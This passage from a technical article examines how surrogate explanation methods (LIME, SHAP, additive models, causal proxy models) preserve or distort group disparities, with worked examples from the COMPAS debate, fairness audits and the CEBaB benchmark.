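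Fidelity often differed between groups. LIME matched the black box's decisions up to 21.4 percentage points less often for the group with the lowest fidelity than on average, and the additive model matched them up to 13.5 points less often. Both maximum gaps occurred with the neural network trained on the bar exam data, which has five racial groups.

These are differences in accuracy, but the theorem concerns signed errors. The next table shows both for the neural networks. All figures are percentage points, and cells with three numbers list the results for LIME, the additive model and the tree, in that order. With five groups, the fidelity gaps are averages over all pairs of groups.

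| Data | Original's demographic parity gap | Difference in accuracy between groups | Difference in mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 16.1 | 20.6 / 2.4 / 3.4 | 0.8 / 0.3 / 0.5 |
| Bar exam | 13.7 | 12.2 / 7.3 / 7.4 | 3.8 / 3.9 / 4.9 |
| Intensive care | 2.0 | 1.4 / 2.2 / 2.0 | 1.7 / 0.9 / 1.9 |
| Reoffending | 21.8 | 2.4 / 0.6 / 2.3 | 1.1 / 1.1 / 1.4 |

On the income and reoffending data, the signed errors are small compared with the original's disparity, so measuring the disparity on a surrogate would give roughly the right answer. On the bar exam data, the tree's signed error is about a third of the disparity. On the intensive-care data, it is almost as large as the disparity, so the tree's disparity could be almost zero or nearly twice the original's. Simple surrogates therefore seem to preserve large disparities better than small ones. When the original was a logistic regression,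 the difference in signed errors never exceeded 2 points.

On the income data, LIME's accuracy differs by 20.6 points between the sexes, but its mean signed error differs by only 0.8 points. Balagopalan and colleagues fitted LIME to probabilities, then measured accuracy after turning each probability into a decision at a 50 per cent threshold. The 0.8 points are therefore a change in the gap between average probabilities. The gap between approval rates could change by more, because a small error can push a borderline case across the threshold.

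The majority group sometimes had the lowest fidelity. For the additive models and trees, Balagopalan and colleagues list the group with the lowest fidelity in each of 16 combinations of dataset, original model and surrogate, and it was the majority in seven of them.

SHAP had no fidelity gap when it used every feature, because it is built so that the shares it assigns to features add up to the original model's output for each person. The lack of a gap doesn't show that SHAP divides the output correctly. Analysts often keep only the most important features to make the explanation readable. When Balagopalan and colleagues dropped features, SHAP's gaps grew significantly. LIME's gaps also tended to grow with fewer features, while those of the global surrogates varied less predictably.

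Balagopalan and colleagues also noticed that fidelity gaps were largest for the least fair black-box models, which predicted income and bar exam results. This is true if fairness means equal accuracy, since the neural networks' accuracy differed between groups by more than 11 points on these datasets and by less than 3 on the other two. A plausible reason is that a group whose outcomes are hard to predict also tends to have a complicated decision boundary, which is hard to imitate. The pattern doesn't hold for demographic parity, since the network that predicted reoffending had the largest parity gap of the four and its surrogates had some of the smallest fidelity gaps.

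### Effects on people's decisions

To estimate how much unequal fidelity might matter, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who sees a model's prediction that a student will pass the bar exam, together with an explanation of it. They kept average fidelity at 85 per cent and moved men's and women's fidelity up to 15 points away from it. The officer's chance of making the right decision depended on both the model and the explanation:

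| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 92.8% | 90% |
| Model is wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

A poor explanation may lead the officer to doubt a correct prediction, which does a little harm, or it may expose a wrong one, which helps a little. The difference in accuracy between decisions about men and decisions about women grew with the fidelity gap. Balagopalan and colleagues estimate that with 60,000 applicants a year, the unfairness of the explanations alone would lead to more than 200 wrong decisions.

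With these probabilities, however, even a 30-point difference in fidelity between the sexes changes the accuracy of decisions by less than one point if the model is equally accurate for both. The inputs are also uncertain, because the figures for good explanations come from a study in which people judged the sentiment of beer reviews, and the figures for poor ones are assumptions. Balagopalan and colleagues say that studies with real users would have to confirm the result.

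### Attempts to reduce the gaps

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to make LIME's fidelity more equal across groups with Just Train Twice, a general method for improving a model on the cases it gets wrong. They fitted LIME's linear model once, gave more weight to the artificial cases it had misclassified, and fitted it again. The method suits LIME because it doesn't require group labels for the artificial cases. When the original models were neural networks, it reduced the fidelity gaps on three of the four datasets but made no difference on the reoffending data. Some gaps of 1 to 2 points remained, including on the income data.

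Balancing the training data for a decision-tree surrogate means repeating cases from smaller groups until all groups are equally common. In tests, this looked promising for the intensive-care network but did not significantly reduce the gaps overall, and it substantially increased the gap for the logistic regression trained on the same data. Balancing may have done so little because extra copies of a case don't help a tree that is too small to represent two groups' boundaries at once.

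Balancing the black-box model's training data didn't solve the problem either. On the bar exam data, it reduced the largest shortfall in LIME's accuracy for any group from 21.4 to 12.6 points but raised the tree's largest shortfall from 11.5 to 17.4 points.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether a fairer original is easier to copy fairly. They used adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network to predict people's groups from the original's predictions and the true labels, while training the original to make the second network fail. The original's demographic parity gap fell from 14 to 9 points on the bar exam data and from 2 to 0.6 on the intensive-care data. They then fitted new surrogates. The table gives the fidelity gaps before and after debiasing, in percentage points. The ranking gap uses AUROC, the chance that a surrogate scores a random case the original classified as positive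 higher than a random case the original classified as negative.

| Data and surrogate | Accuracy gap | Ranking gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bar exam, additive model | 7.3 → 1.5 | 5.2 → 1.4 |
| Bar exam, tree | 7.4 → 0.8 | 5.8 → 7.0 |
| Intensive care, additive model | 2.2 → 1.0 | 1.8 → 0.6 |
| Intensive care, tree | 2.0 → 1.6 | 3.0 → 4.1 |

Accuracy gaps fell in every case but did not disappear, and the trees' ranking gaps rose. The accuracy gaps may have fallen partly because a surrogate can easily imitate a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer, and can do so about equally well for every group. When Balagopalan and colleagues reduced the bar exam model's parity gap to about 1 point, the model predicted that more than 99 per cent of students would pass.

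They had the same difficulty when they removed every feature that carried information about the group. On the bar exam data, each resulting model gave everyone the same answer. On the intensive-care data, ten usable features remained, and the accuracy gaps of the additive models and trees fell to between 0 and 0.6 points. The trees' ranking gaps still reached 6.6 points, partly because the original model predicted death for only about 3 per cent of patients, which makes that measure unstable.

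These remedies try to equalise the amount of error, but a surrogate's disparity depends on the direction. Dai and colleagues' modified version of LIME addresses the direction. It adds a fairness term to the quantity that LIME minimises:

L(f, g, π) + λ₁Ω(g) + λ₂ψ(f, g)

L and Ω are the mismatch and complexity terms of ordinary LIME. The new term ψ is the absolute difference between the two models' demographic parity gaps, measured on the artificial cases LIME generates. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the penalties. By the signed-error theorem, ψ is also the absolute difference between the two groups' mean signed errors, so it penalises exactly the errors that distort a disparity.

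Dai and colleagues tested their method on a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and reoffending. They called the results promising but presented the method as a way to start a discussion, not as a finished proposal. The analyst must assign each artificial case to a group, and matching the disparity among artificial neighbours of one defendant doesn't guarantee a match among real defendants. The fairness term also doesn't penalise errors that cancel out, so a surrogate could satisfy it while misclassifying many people, as long as the average signed error was the same in both groups. Mhasawade and colleagues note that Dai and colleagues say little about how the constraint would improve fidelity.

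### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Later work has confirmed that explanation quality often differs between groups, but most of it has not measured how much of a group disparity the explanations preserve. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites a 2022 follow-up by Dai and colleagues, who found that unequal fidelity is quite common in explanations of neural networks.

In a May 2026 survey, Popoola and Sheppard attribute part of the problem to the shape of the data. A local linear surrogate is less accurate where cases are sparse or the decision boundary bends sharply, and they argue that minority groups are more likely to be in such regions. The seven combinations in which the majority fared worst suggest that this is a tendency at most. Popoola and Sheppard recommend that an audit examine the original model's outcomes before comparing explanations across groups. This order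 would also keep an auditor from relying on a surrogate that shrinks a gap, provided the auditor has the original's decisions and people's group memberships. For the second step, one measure they recommend is the absolute difference between two groups' average explanation quality. This measure doesn't indicate the direction of a surrogate's errors, so an auditor would also need to compute signed errors.

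*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent audit of text models. They applied six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, to five language models and compared explanations of sentences about men and women. Their measures included how far the model's confidence drops when they delete the words an explanation marks as important, how concentrated the explanation is on a few words, and how much it changes when the input changes slightly. Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and training run, 72.4 per cent showed a statistically significant gender difference. In 54.8 per cent, the difference was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation, the conventional threshold for a small effect.

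Dhaini and colleagues tested whether biased training data was the cause by training two models from scratch on pairs of sentences identical except for gendered words. More than 80 per cent of runs still showed a significant difference. But the models' task was to identify the gender in these sentences, so they had to treat male and female words differently. Differences were less frequent on tasks where gender mattered less, such as predicting reoffending. The audit is good evidence that explanation methods can work unequally well on balanced data, but it doesn't show how much of a model's disparity a surrogate would keep.

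Developers can reduce some gaps by changing how they train the original model. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) reports that explanations agreed with human reasons more evenly across groups after a language model was trained to suppress demographic information and to rely on the words people had marked as reasons. This agreement is called plausibility, and an explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model.

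Companies add another source of error when they use a language model to turn SHAP's numbers into prose for applicants. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested five language models on 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, employment and education. One check was whether each text correctly stated which features had helped the person and which had hurt. The most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right for 98.6 per cent of features, and GPT-4o mini for 71.2 per cent.

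Most of the errors (86 per cent) presented a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. In data on Saudi employees, the errors also affected women more than men. One to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. Women were twice as likely as men to have that much experience. As a result, the text was right about whether the most important feature helped or hurt the employee for only 37 per cent of women, against 70 per cent of men.

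Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 such differences in accuracy between groups, none in the two most faithful models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1. Hiding the person's sex, age or other protected attributes from the language model did not remove the differences, because the errors came from other features that were unevenly distributed. In one case, hiding the attribute made the difference worse. GPT-4o mini stated women's feature values correctly 95.6 per cent of the time when given their gender and 84.2 per cent when not.

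## Whether a surrogate relies on the same features as the original

A surrogate can match the original's output for every person in the data, and so reproduce its group disparity exactly, while relying on different features. For example, the lender's model is z = x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ stands for a qualification and x₂ for a favoured postcode. A linear student recovers both weights if the two features vary separately. But if the auditor's data contain only applicants with neither feature, (0, 0), and applicants with both, (1, 1), the student's weights and intercept must satisfy only b = 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b = 3. Any two weights that add up to 3 then match the lender's model on these data.

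| Applicant (x₁, x₂) | Original, x₁ + 2x₂ | Surrogate with weights 3 and 0 | Surrogate with weights 0 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0), not in the data | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 1), not in the data | 2 | 0 | 3 |

An auditor who reads the first surrogate will conclude that the lender ignores postcodes, and one who reads the second will conclude that it uses only postcodes. Both surrogates have perfect fidelity. Ten thousand more applicants of the same two kinds would not help, and a fitting procedure that penalises large weights would give 1.5 and 1.5, which is also wrong. The mistake shows only when an applicant lives in the favoured postcode but lacks the qualification. The lender accepts this applicant because it approves anyone with a score above zero, but the first surrogate does not.

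Real features rarely coincide this neatly, but a few exceptions may not be enough to show that a surrogate relies on different features from the original. If 1 per cent of applicants are exceptions, a surrogate that ignores postcodes still matches at least 99 per cent of the lender's decisions.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Courts in the United States use the COMPAS score to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and reported that the scores were biased against black people. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the evidence.

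Some of that evidence does not depend on a surrogate. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45 per cent of black defendants had received a medium or high score, against 23 per cent of white defendants. Northpointe defended the score using a different definition of fairness. On one common definition the groups look similar, since 63 per cent of black and 59 per cent of white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended.

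The other part is a surrogate, a logistic regression that ProPublica fitted to 6,172 defendants to predict a medium or high score from race, sex, age, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. The weight on being black was 0.477, which ProPublica translated as "45 percent more likely" to get a higher score. That figure is for one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no later offence. The regression gives him a 17.9 per cent chance of a higher score if he is white and 25.9 per cent if he is black. For someone whose chance is already 70 per cent, the same weight raises it only to 79 per cent.

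Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, replicated the finding that a model that includes race predicts COMPAS scores well, but they deny that this shows COMPAS depends on race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so if a surrogate gets the effect of age wrong, the weight on race can compensate for the error.

To find the effect of age, the researchers used the vendor's documentation, which lists age and age at first arrest as the only inputs that lower the score. The lowest score at each age should then belong to people with no record who have just been arrested for the first time. If the formula were linear in age, as documented, these scores would lie on a straight line. Instead they fall by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.032 up to 50 and 0.021 after that (on the raw scale, before conversion to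 a score from 1 to 10).

Rudin and colleagues say that ProPublica wrongly assumed a linear effect of age. ProPublica's published regression instead sorts defendants into three age bands, but the bands have a similar weakness. The regression treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age, while on Rudin and colleagues' curve, age alone separates them by about 0.7 points.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve and trained four types of model to predict the rest of the score, with and without race. Including race reduced the typical error by about 3 per cent at most. In the linear model, the error fell from 0.572 to 0.562. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. They also found that a score based only on age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

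The analysis shows that race isn't needed to predict the score fairly well, but the small reduction in error doesn't rule out a moderate effect of race. The linear model's error would fall by roughly this amount if half of all defendants scored about 0.2 points higher than otherwise similar people. For a defendant under 33, getting almost four years older lowers the score by the same 0.2 points. Rudin and colleagues also lacked the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and the 10 on substance abuse. They worry that COMPAS may use such answers, for example about how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, which could be proxies for race or poverty.

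Jackson and Mendoza replied for Northpointe, and Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote and answer them in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. The company called the published formula an informal description for practitioners that leaves out transformations of the variables. This defends the guide, but it also suggests that Rudin and colleagues were right about age. The company had a better objection to their test of the age curve. The models "without age" still received age at first arrest, which is the same as current age for anyone on a first arrest. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none. The company also objected that Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, while COMPAS counts arrests. When they switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link between the score and criminal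 history.

The vendor, equivant, wrote in *Continuing the Conversation On Bias* that race is not a data element in the assessment, and none of the critics has shown otherwise. But a score can depend on race through other answers, and neither equivant's statement nor ProPublica's regression shows whether it does. Outsiders still cannot say whether a black defendant and a white defendant of the same age and record would tend to get different scores because of the rest of the questionnaire.

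One way to measure this uncertainty is to compare all the surrogates that fit well instead of looking for a single best one. Rudin and colleagues mention work by Fisher and colleagues, who looked among all models that approximate COMPAS well for those that depend most and least on race. A wide range means that the outputs don't determine how much the original model depends on a feature. In the example with two kinds of applicant, the range for the postcode's weight is unlimited.

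The dispute continues, and Rodà (2025) reviews each side's evidence. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found an important mistake in how ProPublica processed its data on reoffending within two years. Many later studies use the same data, so comparisons between COMPAS scores and actual reoffending need some caution.

### Distill-and-Compare

Tan and colleagues designed their comparison of two additive models for situations like this one, where the auditor has a table of past scores and outcomes but cannot run the original on new cases. It works as follows:

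1. Check whether the risk score rises in a straight line with the log-odds of the real outcome, and transform the score if it does not. The COMPAS scores needed no transformation.
2. Train the first model, called the mimic model, to imitate the scores by minimising the average squared difference.
3. Train the second, called the outcome model, on the same people and features to predict what actually happened.
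4. For each value of each feature, subtract its contribution in the outcome model from its contribution in the mimic model. A positive result means that the score attaches more risk to that value than the outcomes support.
5. Repeat the training on many subsets of the data to get a confidence interval for each difference, so that noise doesn't pass for bias.

Tan and colleagues give the mimic model race and sex as features even when the original never received them, to see what a model could learn from them. They take a flat curve for race in the mimic model as a sign that the original is not biased by race, even indirectly. But the curve can be flat even when the original is biased, because if postcode is also in the data, the mimic model can attribute a racial difference to postcodes.

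The method did well on two scores whose inputs were known. One, a simple formula for the risk that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon, gives three points for one circumstance and one point each for two others. The mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave zero to everything else. The other was a Chicago Police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The police said it used eight of the 16 features in the released data. The mimic model gave weight to those eight and none to the rest, which included race and sex. The outcome model did find some signal in the unused features, so they did not get zero weight merely because they were uninformative.

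With COMPAS, the two models showed similar effects for prior offences and most ages, but different effects for race and sex. The COMPAS score attached more risk to being black or female, and less to being white or male, than the outcomes supported. In ProPublica's regression, women also had higher scores than comparable men.

These findings come from a mimic model that reproduced the original's scores poorly. Its typical error was 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 10, while always guessing the average would give an error of 2.9 if scores were spread evenly over that scale. A random forest, a much more flexible model, did no better. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only to 1.98, and cutting the data to 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1, so Tan and colleagues suspect that the data lack important features.

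They also devised a test for missing features. If the score uses a feature that predicts reoffending and the auditor doesn't have it, the mimic model and the outcome model should make their larger errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores they audited. An auditor would especially want to find features that raise some people's scores without predicting reoffending, but the test misses these because leaving them out doesn't make the outcome model less accurate.

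Rudin and colleagues object to fitting additive models to ProPublica's data because features are missing from it. If age is correlated with survey answers that the auditor lacks, the surrogate will use age to make up for them, and its curve for age will be wrong. There is some sign of this, since two models of COMPAS disagree about how it treats teenagers and can hardly both be right. In Tan and colleagues' mimic model, defendants aged 18 and 19 are low risk, whereas in Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction, the contribution of age falls steadily from the youngest defendants onwards.

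Tan and colleagues say they cannot tell what causes any particular difference between the models. Only 3 per cent of the defendants were between 18 and 20, so the curves for that age group may be unreliable. COMPAS may also have a simpler form than the outcome model, or combine features in ways the data do not show. Reoffending here means a new arrest. If the police arrest black people more readily and the score reflects this, both models will contain the same bias and the comparison will not reveal it.

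The approach seems most useful for finding things to investigate. In data from the lender Lending Club, for example, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008 than later, but the company's scores reflected only a small part of that change. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company may have been slow to update its model during the housing crisis. The researchers could not have known to look for this in advance.

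### Limits of LIME and attribution methods

An auditor who can run the model on new cases can use LIME and SHAP to create the missing applicants. But both methods reduce many outputs to one number per feature, which can hide what the model does.

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the version of LIME used for tabular data. When the original model is linear, LIME's average weight for a feature is proportional to the model's sensitivity to that feature, as a user would hope. But the constant of proportionality depends on LIME's settings, including the width of the neighbourhood it samples, and some settings make an important feature disappear from the explanation.

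This version of LIME replaces a number such as income with a yes-or-no feature for whether it falls in the same interval as the applicant's. In an invented example, the original's score equals income in thousands, the applicant earns 45, and the interval is 40 to 60. LIME creates three artificial applicants who earn 30, 50 and 80. Its weight for income is the score inside the interval, 50, minus the weighted average of the two scores outside it. The averaging weights are exp(−d²/2ν²), where d is an artificial applicant's distance from 45 and ν is the kernel width.

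| Width ν | Weighted average outside the interval | LIME's weight for income |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.3 | +19.7 |
| 35 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 54.4 | −4.4 |

This model uses only income, yet LIME assigns this income bracket a positive, zero or negative effect depending on the width setting. A user can guard against this by trying several widths. Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that the surrogate's error near the case being explained generally stays above zero, so a better setting does not make the surrogate an exact copy of the model.

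SHAP has a different problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the model's output minus its average output. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the share it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference case to the case being explained.

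Even in a model with only one feature, the feature's SHAP share can fail to show how changing the feature would affect the output. The share in such a model is the output minus the average output. Suppose the feature is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and an applicant's value is 5. One model gives an approval probability of 10 per cent times the feature, another gives 100 per cent minus that, and a third gives everyone 50 per cent. In all three models, the applicant's output and the average output are both 50 per cent, so SHAP assigns the feature a share of zero. But a higher value would help the applicant in the first model, hurt them in the second and have no effect in the third. A feature can also get a nonzero share when small changes to it have no effect. For example, a model that gives 50 per cent for values from 4 to 6 and 25 per cent elsewhere has an average of 30 per cent, so the feature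 gets a share of +20 points for the same applicant.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is general. Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near a given case, such as whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Let the sensitivity of the user's test be the share of models with the first behaviour that it identifies, and the specificity be the share with the second, each in the worst case. If the user sees only the attributions, then

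specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and a coin toss achieves equality. The proof requires that the type of model be rich enough to contain functions made of a few straight pieces, as neural networks are, and that some of the data used for the average lie outside the neighbourhood in question. A model can then have any behaviour near the case and any attribution at all, because its outputs further away can make up the difference.

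The theorem concerns worst-case models, which ordinary training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions showed how the output changes when a feature moves by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. On simple tabular data, LIME and methods that use the model's local slope could do better. On images, no method did much better than chance, but the features tested were single pixels, and people usually ask about larger regions.

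The theorem has exceptions, since attributions are informative for linear models and the slope at a point correctly describes very small changes. To answer a specific question about a feature, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature, rerunning the model many times and examining the results. An auditor of COMPAS cannot do that without the vendor's cooperation.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds that attributing a function's output to single features can fail even when the function is very simple, if it involves one group of correlated features, but that attributing the output to the whole group can work. In the example with two kinds of applicant, an auditor cannot say how much the postcode counts but can correctly report that the qualification and postcode together add 3 points.

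### What outputs can establish about reasons

Popoola and Sheppard argue formally that no explanation method can certify fair reasoning from a model's inputs and outputs alone. They call explanations fair if people with the same task-relevant features get the same distribution of explanations regardless of group. They state that for any method that uses only inputs and outputs, there is a fair model and an unfair one that it explains identically. The proof takes two models that agree on every case the method tries but differ on others. A developer can also deliberately build a model so that such explanations miss its bias.

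The argument defines fairness only in terms of explanations, so two models that receive the same explanation for every person either both satisfy the definition or both fail it. The claim makes sense only if fairness is a property of how a model actually uses its inputs, which the definition doesn't describe.

The proof also applies only to inputs on which nobody has run the model. The lender's model has two yes-or-no features, so an auditor can run all four possible inputs and learn the whole function. An unfair model cannot then pass for a fair one. With 30 such features there are more than a billion combinations, and testing them all becomes impractical. Even then, the auditor can run the model on the actual applicants and on altered versions of them, which restricts any hidden difference to cases further from real ones. Popoola and Sheppard state that the barrier remains even with infinite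 data, which is true if the records are all like those of the two kinds of applicant, but not if an auditor can choose the inputs.

Their causal argument is stronger. Testing for unfair reasoning requires asking how the model would treat the same person if they belonged to the other group. If the model has a field for group membership, the auditor can change it and compare the outputs without making assumptions about the world. But if the bias works through postcodes, work history or survey answers, the auditor has to decide which of these would have been different if the person had belonged to the other group. That depends on facts about people's lives, so running the model more often doesn't help, and the auditor has to make causal assumptions. This applies to COMPAS, which doesn't take race as an input.

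It is easier to prove that a model relies on a feature than to rule it out. If a lender's model gives scores of 1 and 3 to two applications that differ only in postcode, an auditor has shown that the model uses the postcode. If the scores are the same, the model may still use the postcode for other applications.

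## How causal proxy models copy the original's response to a change

An auditor can change the postcode in a loan application and rerun the lender's model, but a restaurant review has no field for service quality. To test how a model that predicts star ratings from reviews responds to better service, someone would have to rewrite each review as the same customer would have written it if the service had been better. They would need another version of every review for each other change they wanted to test.

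Causal proxy models, which Wu and colleagues presented in 2023 at the machine-learning conference ICML, are surrogates designed to avoid this. Each is a neural network that imitates the original model's outputs on real texts and predicts how those outputs would change if a named concept, such as service, were different. Training requires pairs of texts that differ in one concept, but afterwards a user needs only the real text and the name of the change.

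### CEBaB and the size of an effect

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) released a collection of such pairs. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. For each rewrite, they were asked to make one change, such as making the food bad or removing any mention of noise, and leave everything else alone. The collection has 15,089 texts. The four concepts are food, service, ambiance and noise, and a text can be positive or negative about each one or not mention it.

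Five people labelled every text for each concept, and five gave it a star rating. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" gets four stars, and the same review with a friendly waiter gets five. For 99 per cent of the edits, most labellers agreed that the text now had the intended value.

The edits are only approximate counterfactuals, and Toker and colleagues argue that such a benchmark partly rewards explanation methods for imitating human editors.

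The individual causal concept effect is the change in the original model's output for one text when one concept changes. With an edited text x̃ standing in for the counterfactual of the real text x, the estimate is

effect = f(x̃) − f(x)

where f is the original model. Its output is a list of probabilities, one for each star rating, so the effect is a list of changes. An explanation method has to predict this list without the edited text. Its error is the distance between its prediction and the measured effect, averaged over all test pairs.

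Here is an invented example with three ratings instead of five. The change is from bad to good service.

| | Poor | Mixed | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original's output on the real review | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Original's output on the edited review | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Measured effect | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.40 |
| Predicted effect | −0.10 | −0.20 | +0.30 |
| Prediction minus measurement | +0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |

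The main distance is the L2 error, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Here it is √(0.10² + 0² + 0.10²) = 0.14. A method that predicted no change would have an error of 0.49, which is the size of the effect.

Abraham and colleagues also use two measures that separate direction from size. Cosine distance compares only the two lists' directions and is 0.02 in the example. The norm difference compares only their sizes, 0.49 and 0.37, and is 0.12. The prediction is therefore nearly right about which ratings gain and lose but understates the size of the change.

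### The three losses

A causal proxy model has the same architecture as the original and starts with the original's weights. The original's own weights stay fixed while the copy trains. Wu and colleagues describe two variants, and both use an imitation loss on real texts:

L_imitation = CE(f(x), g(x))

Here g is the copy, and CE is cross-entropy, which distillation uses to measure the mismatch between a teacher's and a student's probabilities. The temperature is 2, and the true star ratings are not used. The copy begins as a duplicate of the original, so it already matches the original on real texts. The imitation loss mainly preserves this match while the other loss changes the copy's weights.

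The input variant adds a second loss:

L_input = CE(f(x̃), g(x, t))

The symbol t stands for a token, a word-like unit that the researchers append to the review to name the change. Each change, such as "service becomes positive" or "food becomes negative", has its own token. In one training step, the copy receives the review with the rude waiter plus the token for good service. Its target is the original's output on the review with the friendly waiter, a review the copy does not receive in that step.

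Each token starts as random numbers, so it gets its meaning only from these targets. To reduce the loss, the copy has to learn how the change affects the original's output and how that effect depends on the rest of the review. If several edited texts could go with the same review and token, the loss is lowest when the copy outputs the average of the original's outputs on them (after the temperature has flattened the probabilities), so the copy learns the response to a typical edit.

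The hidden-state variant names the change in a different way. A hidden state is a list of numbers that a network computes partway between input and output. For BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, Wu and colleagues use a list of 768 numbers in the tenth of its twelve layers and reserve 192 of them for each of the four concepts. A training step for good service goes as follows:

1. Run the copy on a second review, s, which can be any training review with good service, and save its 192 service numbers.
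2. Run the copy on the review with the rude waiter as far as the tenth layer, and replace its service numbers with the saved ones.
3. Let the copy finish its calculation, and compare the result with the original's output on the review with the friendly waiter.

The loss is

L_hidden = CE(f(x̃), g with H ← H(s) (x))

where H is the group of service numbers and H(s) is their value for the second review. The replaced numbers are the copy's only information about the change, so it has to store in them whatever about service affects the rating. The second review may also differ from the first in its food or noise. If the service numbers carried information about food as well, the replacement would bring in the wrong food and increase the loss. This gives the copy a reason to keep the concepts apart.

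The hidden-state variant also has a supporting loss that trains a small network to recover each concept's label from the numbers reserved for that concept. In both variants, the loss on changed texts has three times the weight of the imitation loss.

To explain a prediction, a user runs the copy with the appropriate token or replacement, then subtracts the original's output on the real text from the copy's output. The user no longer needs the edited text.

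### Results on CEBaB

Wu and colleagues trained copies of four models that predict star ratings, using either the human edits or sampled texts as approximate counterfactuals. To sample a text, they looked for a different real review with the desired label for one concept and the same labels as the original review for the other three. Many companies could sample texts this way without paying anyone to write, provided their texts have concept labels.

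The table gives the errors for BERT. All tests used human edits, whatever the copy had trained on.

| Explanation method | L2 error | Cosine distance | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result on each measure | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Input variant, sampled texts | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Input variant, human edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Hidden-state variant, human edits | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
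| Hidden-state variant without L_hidden | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| BERT itself with replaced hidden states | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The copies may have done better only because they had more data, since the earlier methods had no counterfactual texts to train on. Wu and colleagues checked this with S-Learner, a simpler surrogate that predicts the original's output from the four concept labels alone. Adding the human edits to its training data reduced its error only from 0.74 to 0.73. This suggests that extra text is not enough, although S-Learner may also be too simple to benefit from it.

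The result without L_hidden shows that learning to copy ordinary outputs does not produce a usable causal explanation. It doesn't show how such a copy would react to an edited review, because the test replaces hidden states in the copy and never gives it the edited text. BERT itself does just as badly when researchers replace its hidden states, even though its response to an edited review is correct by definition, since that response is what needs explaining. L_hidden adds a place in the network where a user can change the information about service and little else.

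BERT's score in that test provides a baseline for the others. Its L2 error and norm difference are nearly equal, as they would be if the replacement hardly affected the output, so a method that always predicted no effect would probably also have an error of about 0.8. The best earlier method did only slightly better than this baseline, and the causal proxy models reduced the error by a little under half.

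The replacement works only if the second review has the right label. For a copy trained on sampled texts, the error was 0.61 when the researchers chose the second review by its predicted concept label and 0.74 when they chose it at random.

A strong competing method uses no copy of the original model. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, to rewrite each review after seeing six examples of human edits, and then ran the original model on the rewrites. About 4,000 rewrites cost roughly $50. When the original model was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the GPT-3 method had an error of 0.48, against 0.47 for the hidden-state variant. When it was an LSTM, an older type of network, the GPT-3 method did better, with 0.49 against 0.54. When GPT-3's examples were sampled texts instead of human edits, the error for the LSTM rose to 0.76, slightly worse than the best earlier method.

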